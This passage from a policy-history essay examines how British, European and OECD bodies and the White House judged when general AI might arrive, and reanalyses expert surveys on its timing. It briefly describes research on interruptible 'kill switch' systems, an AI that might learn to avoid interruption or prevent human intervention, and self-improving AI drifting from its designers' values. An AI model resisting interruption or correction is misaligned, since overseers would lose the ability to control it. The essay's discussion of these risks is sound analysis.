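The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had meanwhile held its own inquiry into AI, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee opened the inquiry in March 2016, received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

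The result was the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), published on 12 October, the same date as the White House letter. Unlike Walport's paper, it dealt with general AI directly, though briefly. Members noted that translation programs did not understand language as people do, and that such understanding would require general AI, which did not yet exist. They reported a "continuing debate" about whether general AI was possible and when it might be achieved. The passage gives no date and no estimate of how expert opinion was split.

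The committee did quote a warning from a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee neither endorsed nor answered the warning, whereas the White House officials gave reasons to discount such fears.

The members had also heard from people who studied these risks. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence in person, and his institute sent a joint submission with the Cambridge centre and two other groups. In the report, he discusses medical privacy, the unexplained moves of AlphaGo and Britain's lead in thinking about the implications of AI. In June three members visited DeepMind, whose founders had set out to build general AI. Their note covers games, kidney disease, ethics and safety, but not when the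 company expected to succeed.

The joint submission proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the early 1980s. Walport's paper also mentions the Warnock review as a model of public dialogue, so people with very different worries about AI agreed on this precedent. It is less suited to worries about superintelligence. Warnock reported in 1984, six years after the first IVF baby was born. A society can wait until a technology works before reviewing it if the first successes do little harm, but those who feared superintelligence thought the first success might be dangerous.

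The committee's most definite statement on timing was that some of AI's "more transformational impacts" might "still be decades away". This resembles the White House estimate, but the members wrote "might" and meant effects on society in general, which narrow AI could also cause. They also drew a different conclusion, that careful scrutiny should begin at once, because driverless cars and computers that help with cancer diagnosis had already arrived and later uses would raise the same ethical and legal questions.

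They described research on control, including work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. This is difficult because a program rewarded for finishing a task may learn that interruptions reduce its reward. The committee described this work under the heading of verification, which means checking that software does what its makers intended. Its list of issues for serious consideration included safety, but not superintelligence.

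The committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole sector. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to study "recent and potential developments" and advise on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. These terms were broad enough that the commission could have taken up general AI whenever its members chose. Tania Mathias, the acting chair, expressed a similar view in public, saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, but that science fiction was slowly becoming fact (reported by UKTN, 2016).

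The government had already told the committee that it had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". Walport's paper uses almost the same words to describe what many experts felt, which suggests that the two texts shared a draft or an author. The government formally replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. In a British Academy statement (2017), the chairs of the joint Royal Society and British Academy project welcomed the reply because the government had signalled that it would use expertise to find the best principles and "the soundest regulation" for technologies like AI. The statement was about data-driven technology in phones, homes and hospitals.

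### The Lords inquiry of 2017 and 2018

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, appointed a committee on AI in June 2017. Its inquiry, with 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses, was much larger than the one in the Commons, and the committee took a firmer view.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) begins by separating narrow from general AI, much as the White House had done. The committee said it would discuss narrow AI unless otherwise stated, because narrow systems had made the recent progress and would probably affect people's lives most. It wrote that there had been "little to no progress" in general AI, citing written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. This describes the past, and it gives a forecast only if one assumes that the next decades will resemble the previous ones.

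Their own history of the subject includes an older British judgement that did have a date. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, a public funding body, after some leading researchers had promised to solve machine intelligence "within a generation". Lighthill doubted that general-purpose AI was achievable in the twentieth century, if at all. AI researchers objected that he was not a specialist, but he was right about the twentieth century. His forecast covered 27 years, far longer than Walport's horizon, and others could check it because he named a period.

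Many witnesses from AI research told the Lords that films and newspapers had given the public too dark a picture of the technology. In their view, this publicity drew attention to threats that were "still remote", such as superintelligent general AI, and away from more immediate problems. The committee cited Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, and John Naughton, a professor of the public understanding of technology, for this view. The word "still" suggests that the committee meant "remote" in time rather than unlikely, but the committee gave no number of years.

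These witnesses also had a stake in their forecast, because they worried about how the opposite forecast would affect their work. They wanted the public to hear more about the benefits of AI, and feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. They could still have been right about general AI, and they probably knew more about it than anyone else in the room. Other witnesses blamed the researchers themselves. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants, and David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, asked why researchers weren't helping journalists to get the story right.

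The Lords concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Of these British bodies, the Lords came closest to the White House position, because they considered superintelligence and explicitly set it aside. Unlike the White House, they gave no date. Their recommendations covered data monopolies, biased datasets, skills, legal liability and the misuse of research, and included a global summit to agree norms for AI. They opposed AI-specific regulation "at this stage".

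Ministers replied to the recommendations one by one in June 2018, in the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). They promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI" and described the new institutions they were setting up, including an Office for Artificial Intelligence and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The introduction and the replies on public understanding and data do not mention general AI. The Lords had already described superintelligence as a distraction from more pressing matters, so ministers had little reason to raise it. Ministers were willing to plan well beyond five years on other subjects, and their first AI "mission" was to transform the early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030.

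### The National AI Strategy of 2021

The AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government, made the next call for a longer view. Its *AI Roadmap* asked for a national strategy that would set priorities and "a time frame". In February 2021 ministers cited the roadmap in their *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, which answered a follow-up report from the Lords.

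Two departments and the Office for Artificial Intelligence published the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021. They presented it as a "ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower". It was a statement of government policy, and its horizon ran to 2031, at least twice as far ahead as that of Walport's paper.

The strategy includes a sentence on the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI, meaning general AI whose goals differ from what people want. "Long-term" doesn't give a clear date, because in a ten-year plan it might refer to the years after 2031 or to a danger that would take many years to deal with whenever it came.

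## General AI in the advice of the European Commission and the OECD

In December 2018, the European Commission's scientists gave a rough date for general AI, which they had taken from the White House. The Commission's ethics advisers did not discuss general AI. The Commission's expert group put the most worrying form of general AI in "the very distant future" and did not give a year. The OECD's staff thought general AI might arrive this century.

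### The Joint Research Centre's borrowed estimate

The Joint Research Centre published *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* on 4 December 2018. Its researchers devoted two sentences to when general AI would arrive, at the end of a passage on social robots. They wrote that general AI "would involve the development of consciousness" and was "many years away". They also reported a "current consensus" among private-sector experts that it would not arrive "for several decades", citing the National Science and Technology Council's main report of 2016.

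The European researchers wrote "several" decades, whereas the White House had written "at least decades". "Several" usually means three or more, so a European reader would probably have placed the earliest date in the late 2040s, about ten years later than the American wording allows. The researchers called the consensus "current", although their source was more than two years old. They also left out the American footnote about some experts who expected general AI by 2030.

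Another difference is that the Joint Research Centre's definition of general AI required consciousness, while the White House's did not. The centre therefore applied a date for machines that meet the White House definition to conscious machines, which might arrive much later or never. It would also be hard to know when a conscious machine had arrived, since scientists have no widely accepted theory of consciousness.

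For these reasons the passage is weak evidence about timing. Counting the centre as a second official body that independently expected a long wait would count the American consensus twice. The passage does show that the White House estimate had influence in Europe, where it reached the Commission's own scientists without the qualifications that the Americans had put in a footnote.

The borrowing is a little surprising, because the centre described its report as the product of independent research and did much original work on other questions. Its researchers counted the companies and institutes active in AI, and found that the United States, Europe and China each had about a quarter of the key players. They also gave reasons for judging that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, then 12 years away, was "ambitious but achievable", but they gave no reasons of their own for the date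 of general AI.

Their account of recent progress contains a reason to doubt that general AI was far off. Researchers had once believed that a computer must understand a language and its structure before it could translate it. For many practical uses, processing millions of sentences and learning the contexts in which words appear turned out to be enough. The House of Commons committee had said that a machine would need general AI to understand what it translated. If more data could replace understanding in translation, it might do so in other skills. The centre's researchers didn't draw this conclusion, and a useful translation program is still far from a machine that can do everything.

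They knew how badly forecasts about technology can fail. In their introduction, they recalled that writers in 1995 had expected the internet to make distance irrelevant and cities decline, but cities kept growing. This is a reason for caution about both early and late dates for general AI.

### The ethics group and the think tank

In March 2018, nine months before the centre's report, the Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, adopted a short statement on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) does not mention general AI or superintelligence, and gives no estimate of when machines might match people.

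The ethics group's members knew how fast the technology was moving. They noted that Google Brain, one of Google's research teams, was developing AI that "allegedly builds AI better and faster than humans can", and that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, went from not knowing the rules of chess to world-champion level in four hours. An AI that builds better AI is the first step in the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, but the group used both examples to argue that people cannot follow how such systems reach their results, and so cannot properly check them for errors or bias.

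The statement's central argument is about the word "autonomous". In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to set one's own norms and choose one's own goals. The members held that only human beings have this capacity. They concluded that no machine, "however advanced and sophisticated", can be autonomous in this sense, have the moral standing of a person, or take over a person's moral responsibility. They therefore argued that people must keep meaningful control over what machines do, especially in decisions about other people.

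If this argument is right, it applies to a spam filter as much as to a superintelligent machine, so the members did not need to ask when such a machine would arrive. That explains their silence on timing at least as well as a belief that general AI was far off, although they gave no reason themselves. JASON, the group of scientists that advised the Pentagon, had made a similar distinction between two meanings of autonomy, but used it to argue that better weapons were not a step towards general AI.

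The argument concludes that people should stay in control, but it does not address the doubt, common to those who feared superintelligence, that people would be able to. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies came close to this problem when it asked for systems transparent and predictable enough for users to "intervene or terminate them". Transparency and predictability help as long as the machine is unable or unwilling to prevent the intervention, but the group's members did not consider a machine that could prevent it.

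They did ask governments to look further ahead. They thought current discussions lacked an overview of the technologies likely to be "studied, developed and implemented in the next decade", which left a blind spot in regulation. Such an overview would have included general AI if it covered technologies under study, since DeepMind and others were already working towards it. If it covered only technologies in use by the end of the decade, it would probably have left general AI out, because a decade from 2018 ends two years before the earliest date in the American footnote.

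The statement describes the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles from the Future of Life Institute, as part of a leading initiative for responsible AI. Several of the principles deal with superintelligence and self-improving systems. The ethics group praised the initiative but did not discuss those principles.

According to Delft Design for Values' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the statement, which ran to about 20 pages, was the basis for the ethics guidelines that the Commission planned to develop next. The Delft institute had a stake in the statement, because its scientific director, Jeroen van den Hoven, had been the rapporteur.

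The European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's in-house think tank, published its own note on AI in the same month, with a much more alarming opening, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reproduced in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst." It then described a danger to the survival of humankind from people who use AI "in bad faith" and bring about totalitarianism and war. Narrow AI could be enough for that, as President Obama had said about a program that attacks nuclear codes. Hawking's warning to the BBC in 2014 had been about full AI. The think tank cited him in support of a different worry, and its opening gave no date for either full AI or such misuse.

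### The expert group's disagreement

The High-Level Expert Group went further than the Commission's other advisers, and its members fell out over the subject. On 18 December 2018, two weeks after the Joint Research Centre's report, the group of 52 outsiders published a draft for public comment. A section of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) deals with "potential longer-term concerns". It names three:

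- **Artificial consciousness:** AI systems that may have subjective experience, and could therefore suffer.
- **Artificial moral agents:** systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them.
- **Self-improving general AI:** general AI that develops more powerful general AI without supervision.

The experts wrote that these "today still seem to belong to the very distant future", but they named no year and were not writing about general AI as such. Their third example does not cover a general AI that does not improve itself, or that improves itself only under human supervision, so a reader could accept the passage and still expect general AI by 2040.

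Their reason for taking the third danger seriously, given in a footnote, was that a self-improving general AI might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them". An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. If designers gave a machine exactly the right goals, and each new generation had a 99 percent chance of keeping them, the chance that the goals would survive 100 generations would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The American research plan of 2016 had called for research on the same problem, under the name of stable values.

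The draft also gives a general argument for paying attention to unlikely events. The experts thought that these scenarios might be very unlikely but could do very great harm. Risk assessors often multiply the probability of a danger by the harm it would cause. A danger with a one in ten chance of causing 10 units of harm has an expected harm of 1 unit, while one with a one in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 units has an expected harm of 10. On this reasoning, a government should give more attention to the second danger, even though it will almost certainly never happen. The experts therefore proposed to "invest resources" in reducing the uncertainty about long-term risks.

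In the main text they suggested that the probability might be very low, which is in some tension with the next footnote. There they described "black swans", events so rare that nobody may have observed one, and wrote that their probability cannot be computed with scientific methods. If that applies to self-improving general AI, then "very low" and "very distant" were both impressions. The draft cites no survey or forecast for either.

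Some members did not agree that these matters should worry anyone. In a notice above the section, they wrote that it had been "highly controversial" and that they had not agreed on how far the examples raise concerns. A milder notice covers the whole list of critical concerns, which also includes covert identification, machines that pass for people, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. There the members also reported no agreement, but they called their discussions "lively". The long-term section was therefore probably the most disputed of the five.

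The notice does not record who took which side, or whether anyone disagreed about dates. The disagreement was about how much concern was justified, which does not show whether the members' timelines differed. Two members could both have expected general AI in 80 years, with one wanting research to start at once and the other regarding the whole subject as a distraction.

The group asked the public for views on this point. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The group presented the final guidelines on 8 April. They kept many of the draft's core elements in a simpler framework, according to *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The draft's ten requirements for trustworthy AI became seven. The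 European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary, lists them: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The summary does not mention general AI.

The full text of the final guidelines kept a short passage on longer-term concerns, but the group weakened it. It moved the examples (general AI, consciousness and moral agents) into a footnote and added superintelligence. According to the footnote, some people consider these long-term concerns, while many others believe they are unrealistic. The group also removed the reference to the "very distant future" and replaced the proposal to invest resources with a call for regular assessments of the subject.

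So the public consultation did not settle the argument. The group now described the dispute as one between "some" and "many others" rather than as its own, which suggests that the sceptics had the advantage. The change also removed the only phrase about timing, so the final guidelines present general AI as controversial but don't mention when anyone expected it.

The group's definition paper, which accompanied the guidelines, uses general AI as an ordinary technical term for a system that can perform most activities that humans can. It describes narrow AI as a system for one or a few tasks, and classes the systems then in use as narrow. The missing abilities it mentions include common sense, self-awareness and a machine's ability to define its own purpose. It gives no date for general AI. Performing "most activities" is easier than performing the full range of cognitive tasks in the White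 House definition, but self-awareness is a much harder test than anything in that definition.

### How AI Watch rated the readiness of AI

The Joint Research Centre returned to the future of AI in 2020 with a method that avoided the question of general AI. AI Watch, a service that the Commission had launched in December 2018 to monitor AI in Europe, wanted to know how close particular technologies were to everyday use. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, used a scale that NASA had introduced for space technology and that the Commission had adapted for research funding. It has nine levels:

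- **Levels 1 to 4, in the laboratory:** researchers observe basic principles, formulate a concept, prove it by experiment and show that the parts work together under controlled conditions.
- **Levels 5 and 6, in realistic conditions:** engineers test first the components and then a prototype in an environment close to the real one.
- **Levels 7 to 9, in the real world:** a prototype works in its intended setting, the finished system passes its tests and certification, and finally people use it successfully.

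The scale suits a rocket engine better than it suits AI, because an AI technology can be ready for a simple version of a job and nowhere near ready for the full one. The researchers pointed out that machine translation has no single readiness level unless one also specifies how general the translation has to be. They therefore rated each technology several times, from a narrow version to a very general one. Their ratings for three technologies show the pattern:

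| Technology | Narrowest version | Middle version | Most general version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 9 | 7 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Home cleaning robots | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Negotiation agents | 9 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 |

The narrowest cleaning robot vacuums a floor or washes a window. The middle version has to handle varied household objects, for example by folding laundry, and the most general one does many different chores. The narrowest virtual assistant is a chatbot that recognises keywords about train tickets, while the most general can hold a professional conversation on any topic, understand irony and anticipate what its user needs.

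Even that last assistant would not be a general AI. The researchers did not expect it to carry out complex reasoning or make sophisticated decisions, which they assigned to other technologies. General AI is not among the 12 technologies they rated. They warned against aiming at "some vague understanding of 'artificial general intelligence'", and called human-level machine intelligence a dubious term, because nobody can properly evaluate progress towards either. Surveys of AI researchers ask when something very similar will arrive. If the AI Watch researchers were right, respondents may have quite different machines in mind.

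The ratings support part of the White House's technical argument. The American officials had written of a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and the AI Watch charts show readiness falling as generality increases, often steeply. The researchers considered how steep the decline was, because a gradual one suggests that the main ideas already exist and need only steady work, while a steep one suggests that a discovery is still needed. The steepness depends partly on how the researchers divided up the levels, though. They acknowledged that splitting one hard level into two or three easier ones can make a steep decline look gradual.

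A technology with a low readiness rating may still mature quickly. The National Science and Technology Council had reported that major advances took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to a mature industry, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave BERT as a much faster example. Google took this language model from a new technique to a working part of its search engine in less than a year. They noted that large technology companies could move this fast in some cases, and that the readiness of the most general assistants might be rising rapidly because of heavy investment.

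The researchers also gave self-driving cars as an example of delay. A few years earlier, carmakers and journalists had promised that by 2020 people would always ride in the back seat. In 2020 the researchers still put fully self-driving cars at readiness levels 1 to 3, because even simple parts of the task, such as tracking the objects around a car, had turned out to be harder than expected. BERT and self-driving cars both used deep learning and had the backing of rich companies, and someone who knew only their readiness levels could not have predicted which would arrive first.

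The researchers also saw a danger that funding based on the readiness scale could steer work away from general methods. European research programmes often ask applicants to reach a certain readiness level, and the easiest way to do so is to solve a narrow version of the problem with many special adjustments. The American research plan had raised the concern that companies would not pay for long-term work on general AI, and the researchers thought public funding might be biased against such work too.

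They complained that people pay more attention to the first time a machine does something than to how it does it. The first AlphaGo paper had attracted more public interest than later work that extended its techniques to other board games and did without human knowledge of the games. Yet the later work was more relevant to general AI. The White House officials had based much of their case on the observation that each problem seemed to need its own method, but in the later work one method had begun to work for several problems, though only within board games.

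The ratings came from the researchers and a panel of specialists who reviewed them. The researchers accepted that a larger group with a formal method of combining opinions would have been more reliable, and they hoped eventually to base the levels on test results. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues returned to the exercise for AI Watch in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (2022).

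### The OECD's date and its skills test

In *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, published in June 2019, the OECD's staff contrasted existing narrow systems with a hypothetical general AI and noted that opinions about general AI varied widely. They reported that experts wanted the discussion to be realistic about time scales. The same experts agreed that general AI, which might arrive during the twenty-first century, would greatly amplify the opportunities and risks of narrow AI.

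In 2019, the rest of the century was more than 80 years. Someone who expected general AI in 2030 could accept that statement, as could someone who expected it in 2095, and the word "perhaps" leaves room for those who thought it would never come. The statement is consistent with the White House estimate only because it is broad enough to fit nearly every estimate. Unlike the American wording, it does not imply that governments have decades to spare.

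The month before, the member governments had adopted the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which contains its AI Principles. An expert group of more than 50 people from governments, business, trade unions, universities and elsewhere did the preparatory work. The Recommendation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Under its principles, such systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, and the people who build and run them should be accountable. The Recommendation has no separate rules for general AI and no timeline for its arrival, but its definition would cover a general AI working on goals that people had given it.

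The OECD had also sponsored a more practical forecast, Stuart Elliott's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017). It compared computers with workers by using the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults in dozens of countries on literacy, numeracy and solving problems with a computer. An easy literacy question might ask someone to find information in a short text, and harder questions require them to compare or interpret several texts.

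Elliott asked 11 computer scientists to judge which of the questions the computer technology of the time could answer. He then compared their ratings with adults' scores and with how often people used these skills at work. He concluded that only 13 percent of workers used the skills every day at a level clearly above that of computers. Three of the computer scientists also gave ratings for 2026 and expected computers to answer more of the questions by then.

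The 13 percent figure does not conflict with the Joint Research Centre's view that general AI was "many years away". Elliott's experts judged whether machines could answer set questions, usually with a system that engineers would have to build for the purpose. Full marks in 2026 would not mean that general AI had arrived, because the machine could still be unable to run a meeting, fix a tap or learn a new trade.

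Anyone can check the study, which is an advantage over the other European and OECD statements on the future of AI. In 2026 a researcher can give the same questions to a machine and count the correct answers. The study's weaknesses are that it used few experts, only three of whom made predictions, and that in 2016 they judged what computers could do without running the test on any.

### The case for writing rules around existing systems

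The Commission turned much of this advice into policy without needing to predict when general AI would arrive. Its White Paper of February 2020 proposed rules for high-risk AI, which it identified by a system's sector and use. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that would ban a few practices, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, place strict duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and make chatbots disclose that they are machines. The proposal has no category for general AI and bases the strictness of its rules mainly on a system's intended purpose.

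There was a good case for this approach. Automated systems were already screening job applicants and imposing fines, and the people affected needed protection regardless of when general AI might arrive. A law also has to cover something a court can identify. Inspectors can measure how often a face recognition system confuses two people, but they had no general AI to test. The AI Watch researchers complained that progress towards general AI cannot be properly evaluated, which would be an even bigger problem for a judge than for a scientist.

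Some of the work on regulating existing AI would also help with general AI. An authority that has learned to inspect recruitment software will be better prepared for a more capable system than one without that experience, and rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight are useful at many levels of ability. A government that expected general AI in 2035 could therefore support such rules as readily as one that expected it in 2100, as long as it did not treat them as sufficient. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence called its draft a "living document" that would need regular updates as the technology changed.

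The approach works less well for a system without one main purpose. A company that sells recruitment software knows which duties apply to it. The maker of an assistant that can screen applicants, give medical advice and write computer code may not intend any of these specific uses, so the duties could fall on customers who know far less about how the system works. Open-ended assistants, which AI Watch had put at levels 1 to 3, would raise this problem well before general AI arrived.

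Rules for existing systems also offer little protection against the danger described in the expert group's footnote, because testing a machine before its release does not tell an inspector about the successors it might design. Legislators also cannot always wait for a new kind of system to appear before amending the law. The Commission took 14 months to turn its White Paper into a legal proposal, which Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate, while Google had begun using BERT in its search engine less than a year after the technique was new.

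## What expert forecasts said about the date and how the White House used them

The White House claimed that experts agreed on a long wait for general AI, but it cited no poll to support this. A later chapter of its main report includes a survey of AI researchers. Many respondents saw a substantial chance of roughly human-level AI within 20 years, the same period in which the White House called general AI "very unlikely".

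### The survey by Müller and Bostrom

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent 549 people a questionnaire about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that they avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might have put some researchers off or tied the survey to one camp. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a machine would exist, or answered "never".

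Müller and Bostrom wrote to people with quite different views of the field. Those who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI often doubted claims of easy progress, while those from two conferences on general AI wanted researchers to pursue it directly. Müller and Bostrom also approached a Greek association of published AI researchers and the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

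| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The National Science and Technology Council gave 2040 as the date for even odds of general AI. That is the correct median for all 170 replies together, but 72 of them came from people at the general AI conferences, who gave the earliest date. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Officials who wanted to stress a long wait could have reported the most-cited authors' date of 2050, so they evidently did not pick the figure that suited them best. They did leave out the dates for a 10 percent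 chance, which were four to eight years away in 2016.

They also wrote that 80 percent of respondents believed human-level general AI would eventually arrive. Müller and Bostrom don't give that figure. It may come from the 16.5 percent who answered "never" when asked by what year they saw a 90 percent chance, or from the 17.8 percent who thought no research method would ever contribute to the goal. But someone can think an event is likely without ever being 90 percent sure of it. Only 4.1 percent answered "never" when asked about a 50 percent chance, so about 96 percent thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would eventually reach at least 50 percent.

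The medians leave out the people who answered "never". This hardly affects the 50 percent date, because only seven people gave that answer. It matters more for the 90 percent date, where 28 people did, so the median for all 170 replies must be later than 2075.

The survey asked about a machine that could do most jobs, which also differs from general AI as the White House defined it. Such a machine might arrive before general AI, because it would not have to do everything people do with their minds. It might also arrive later, because many jobs, such as nursing and plumbing, involve physical work, which the White House definition leaves out. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have made clear whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

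The median respondent also saw a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of matching them, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. The most-cited authors' median estimates were 5 and 50 percent. On average, respondents gave a 31 percent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad, including 18 percent for "extremely bad". The most-cited authors gave 21 percent, including 8 percent for "extremely bad". The officials mentioned that most respondents expected machines to surpass people eventually, but left out these estimates of how soon that would happen and how likely the effect was to be bad.

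### The implied chance by 2036

The period in Holdren and Smith's letter ends in October 2036. Müller and Bostrom did not ask about that year, but a straight line between the 10 and 50 percent dates gives an estimate. For all respondents, the probability rises from 10 percent in 2022 to 50 percent in 2040, which puts it at about 41 percent in 2036 (10 + 40 × 14/18). For the most-cited authors, it rises from 10 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2050, which puts it at about 28 percent in 2036 (10 + 40 × 12/26).

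Few people would call a 28 percent chance very unlikely, since it is slightly higher than the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards. The figure is about 31 percent for both the philosophers and the Greek researchers.

These figures are rough, and nobody in the survey gave them. The straight line assumes that every year adds the same amount of probability. If the chance of arrival is instead the same each year until the machine arrives, the results are slightly higher, at 43 and 31 percent. If researchers thought most of the probability lay just before 2050, the result for the most-cited authors would be lower, though never below the 10 percent they had already reached in 2024. The median dates for 10 and 50 percent may also come from different people, since someone who gives an early date for 10 percent can give a very late one for 50. The answers were more than three years old when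 the White House published its report.

If "very unlikely" means less than one in ten, at least half of the most-cited authors who named a year for a 10 percent chance disagreed with the letter, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the line. They named 2024 or earlier, and the probability that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, so they also gave at least 10 percent by 2036. Everyone who named a year from 2025 to 2036 disagreed with the letter too.

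The officials' best reply is that 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not answer. If all 71 expected high-level machine intelligence after 2100, only about 15 of the 100 would have given even odds of it by 2050. Sceptics had a reason not to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Two were most-cited authors, who gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the third, from the philosophy conference, gave later dates. Three answers are far too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to respond.

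### Other polls and panels

The strongest support for the officials comes from an older poll, which Müller and Bostrom were the first to publish. The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking 50 years of AI asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent chose more than 50 years, another 41 percent chose never, and only 7 percent chose 25 years or less. The question is closer to the White House definition of general AI than Müller and Bostrom's own wording is, and the audience included many prominent researchers. But the poll was ten years old by 2016, and its respondents had not yet seen what deep learning could do.

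A more recent poll also supported the officials' view. About three weeks before they published, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported the results in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

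Etzioni's poll is weaker evidence of the consensus that the White House described than it looks, because it asked about superintelligence, which may come long after general AI, and let each person choose only one period. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance within 25 years and a 70 percent chance later would have chosen "more than 25 years", just like someone who was certain of the later date. Such a poll records only people's best guesses, while Müller and Bostrom's method also shows how uncertain people are. Most experts could therefore have expected general AI to be more than 20 years off without thinking it very unlikely to come sooner.

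The officials named two expert panels as attempts to forecast the future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, convened the first, on long-term AI futures, in 2008 and 2009. Its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control over machines, but they did not publish a date for general AI. The second was the 17-member panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. Its members saw no imminent threat to humankind from AI and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

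Both panels support the view that general AI was not about to arrive, but neither supports a particular estimate of how many decades it would take. AI100's report covered a period ending in 2030, six years earlier than the one in the White House letter. Panels also tend to publish what all their members can accept, so readers can't tell how many members gave an early date a 10 or 20 percent chance.

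In 2016, while the officials were holding their workshops, Katja Grace and colleagues were running a better survey. They wrote to researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about one in five. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* came out in May 2017, seven months too late for the White House to use. It defined high-level machine intelligence much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2025 and 50 percent by 2061.

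A straight line between these dates gives about 22 percent by 2036. The later median gives the officials' view some support, but 22 percent is still hard to describe as "very unlikely". The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the date for even odds moved to more than 120 years away, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap of more than 70 years between the two answers suggests that the researchers did not have firm views about the date.

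### Why the officials distrusted long-range forecasts

The National Science and Technology Council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and gave its reasons in footnote 45. The footnote includes the finding that forecasts more than ten years ahead are rarely more accurate than a coin flip. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that finding comes from a review that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, wrote in 2012 for the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

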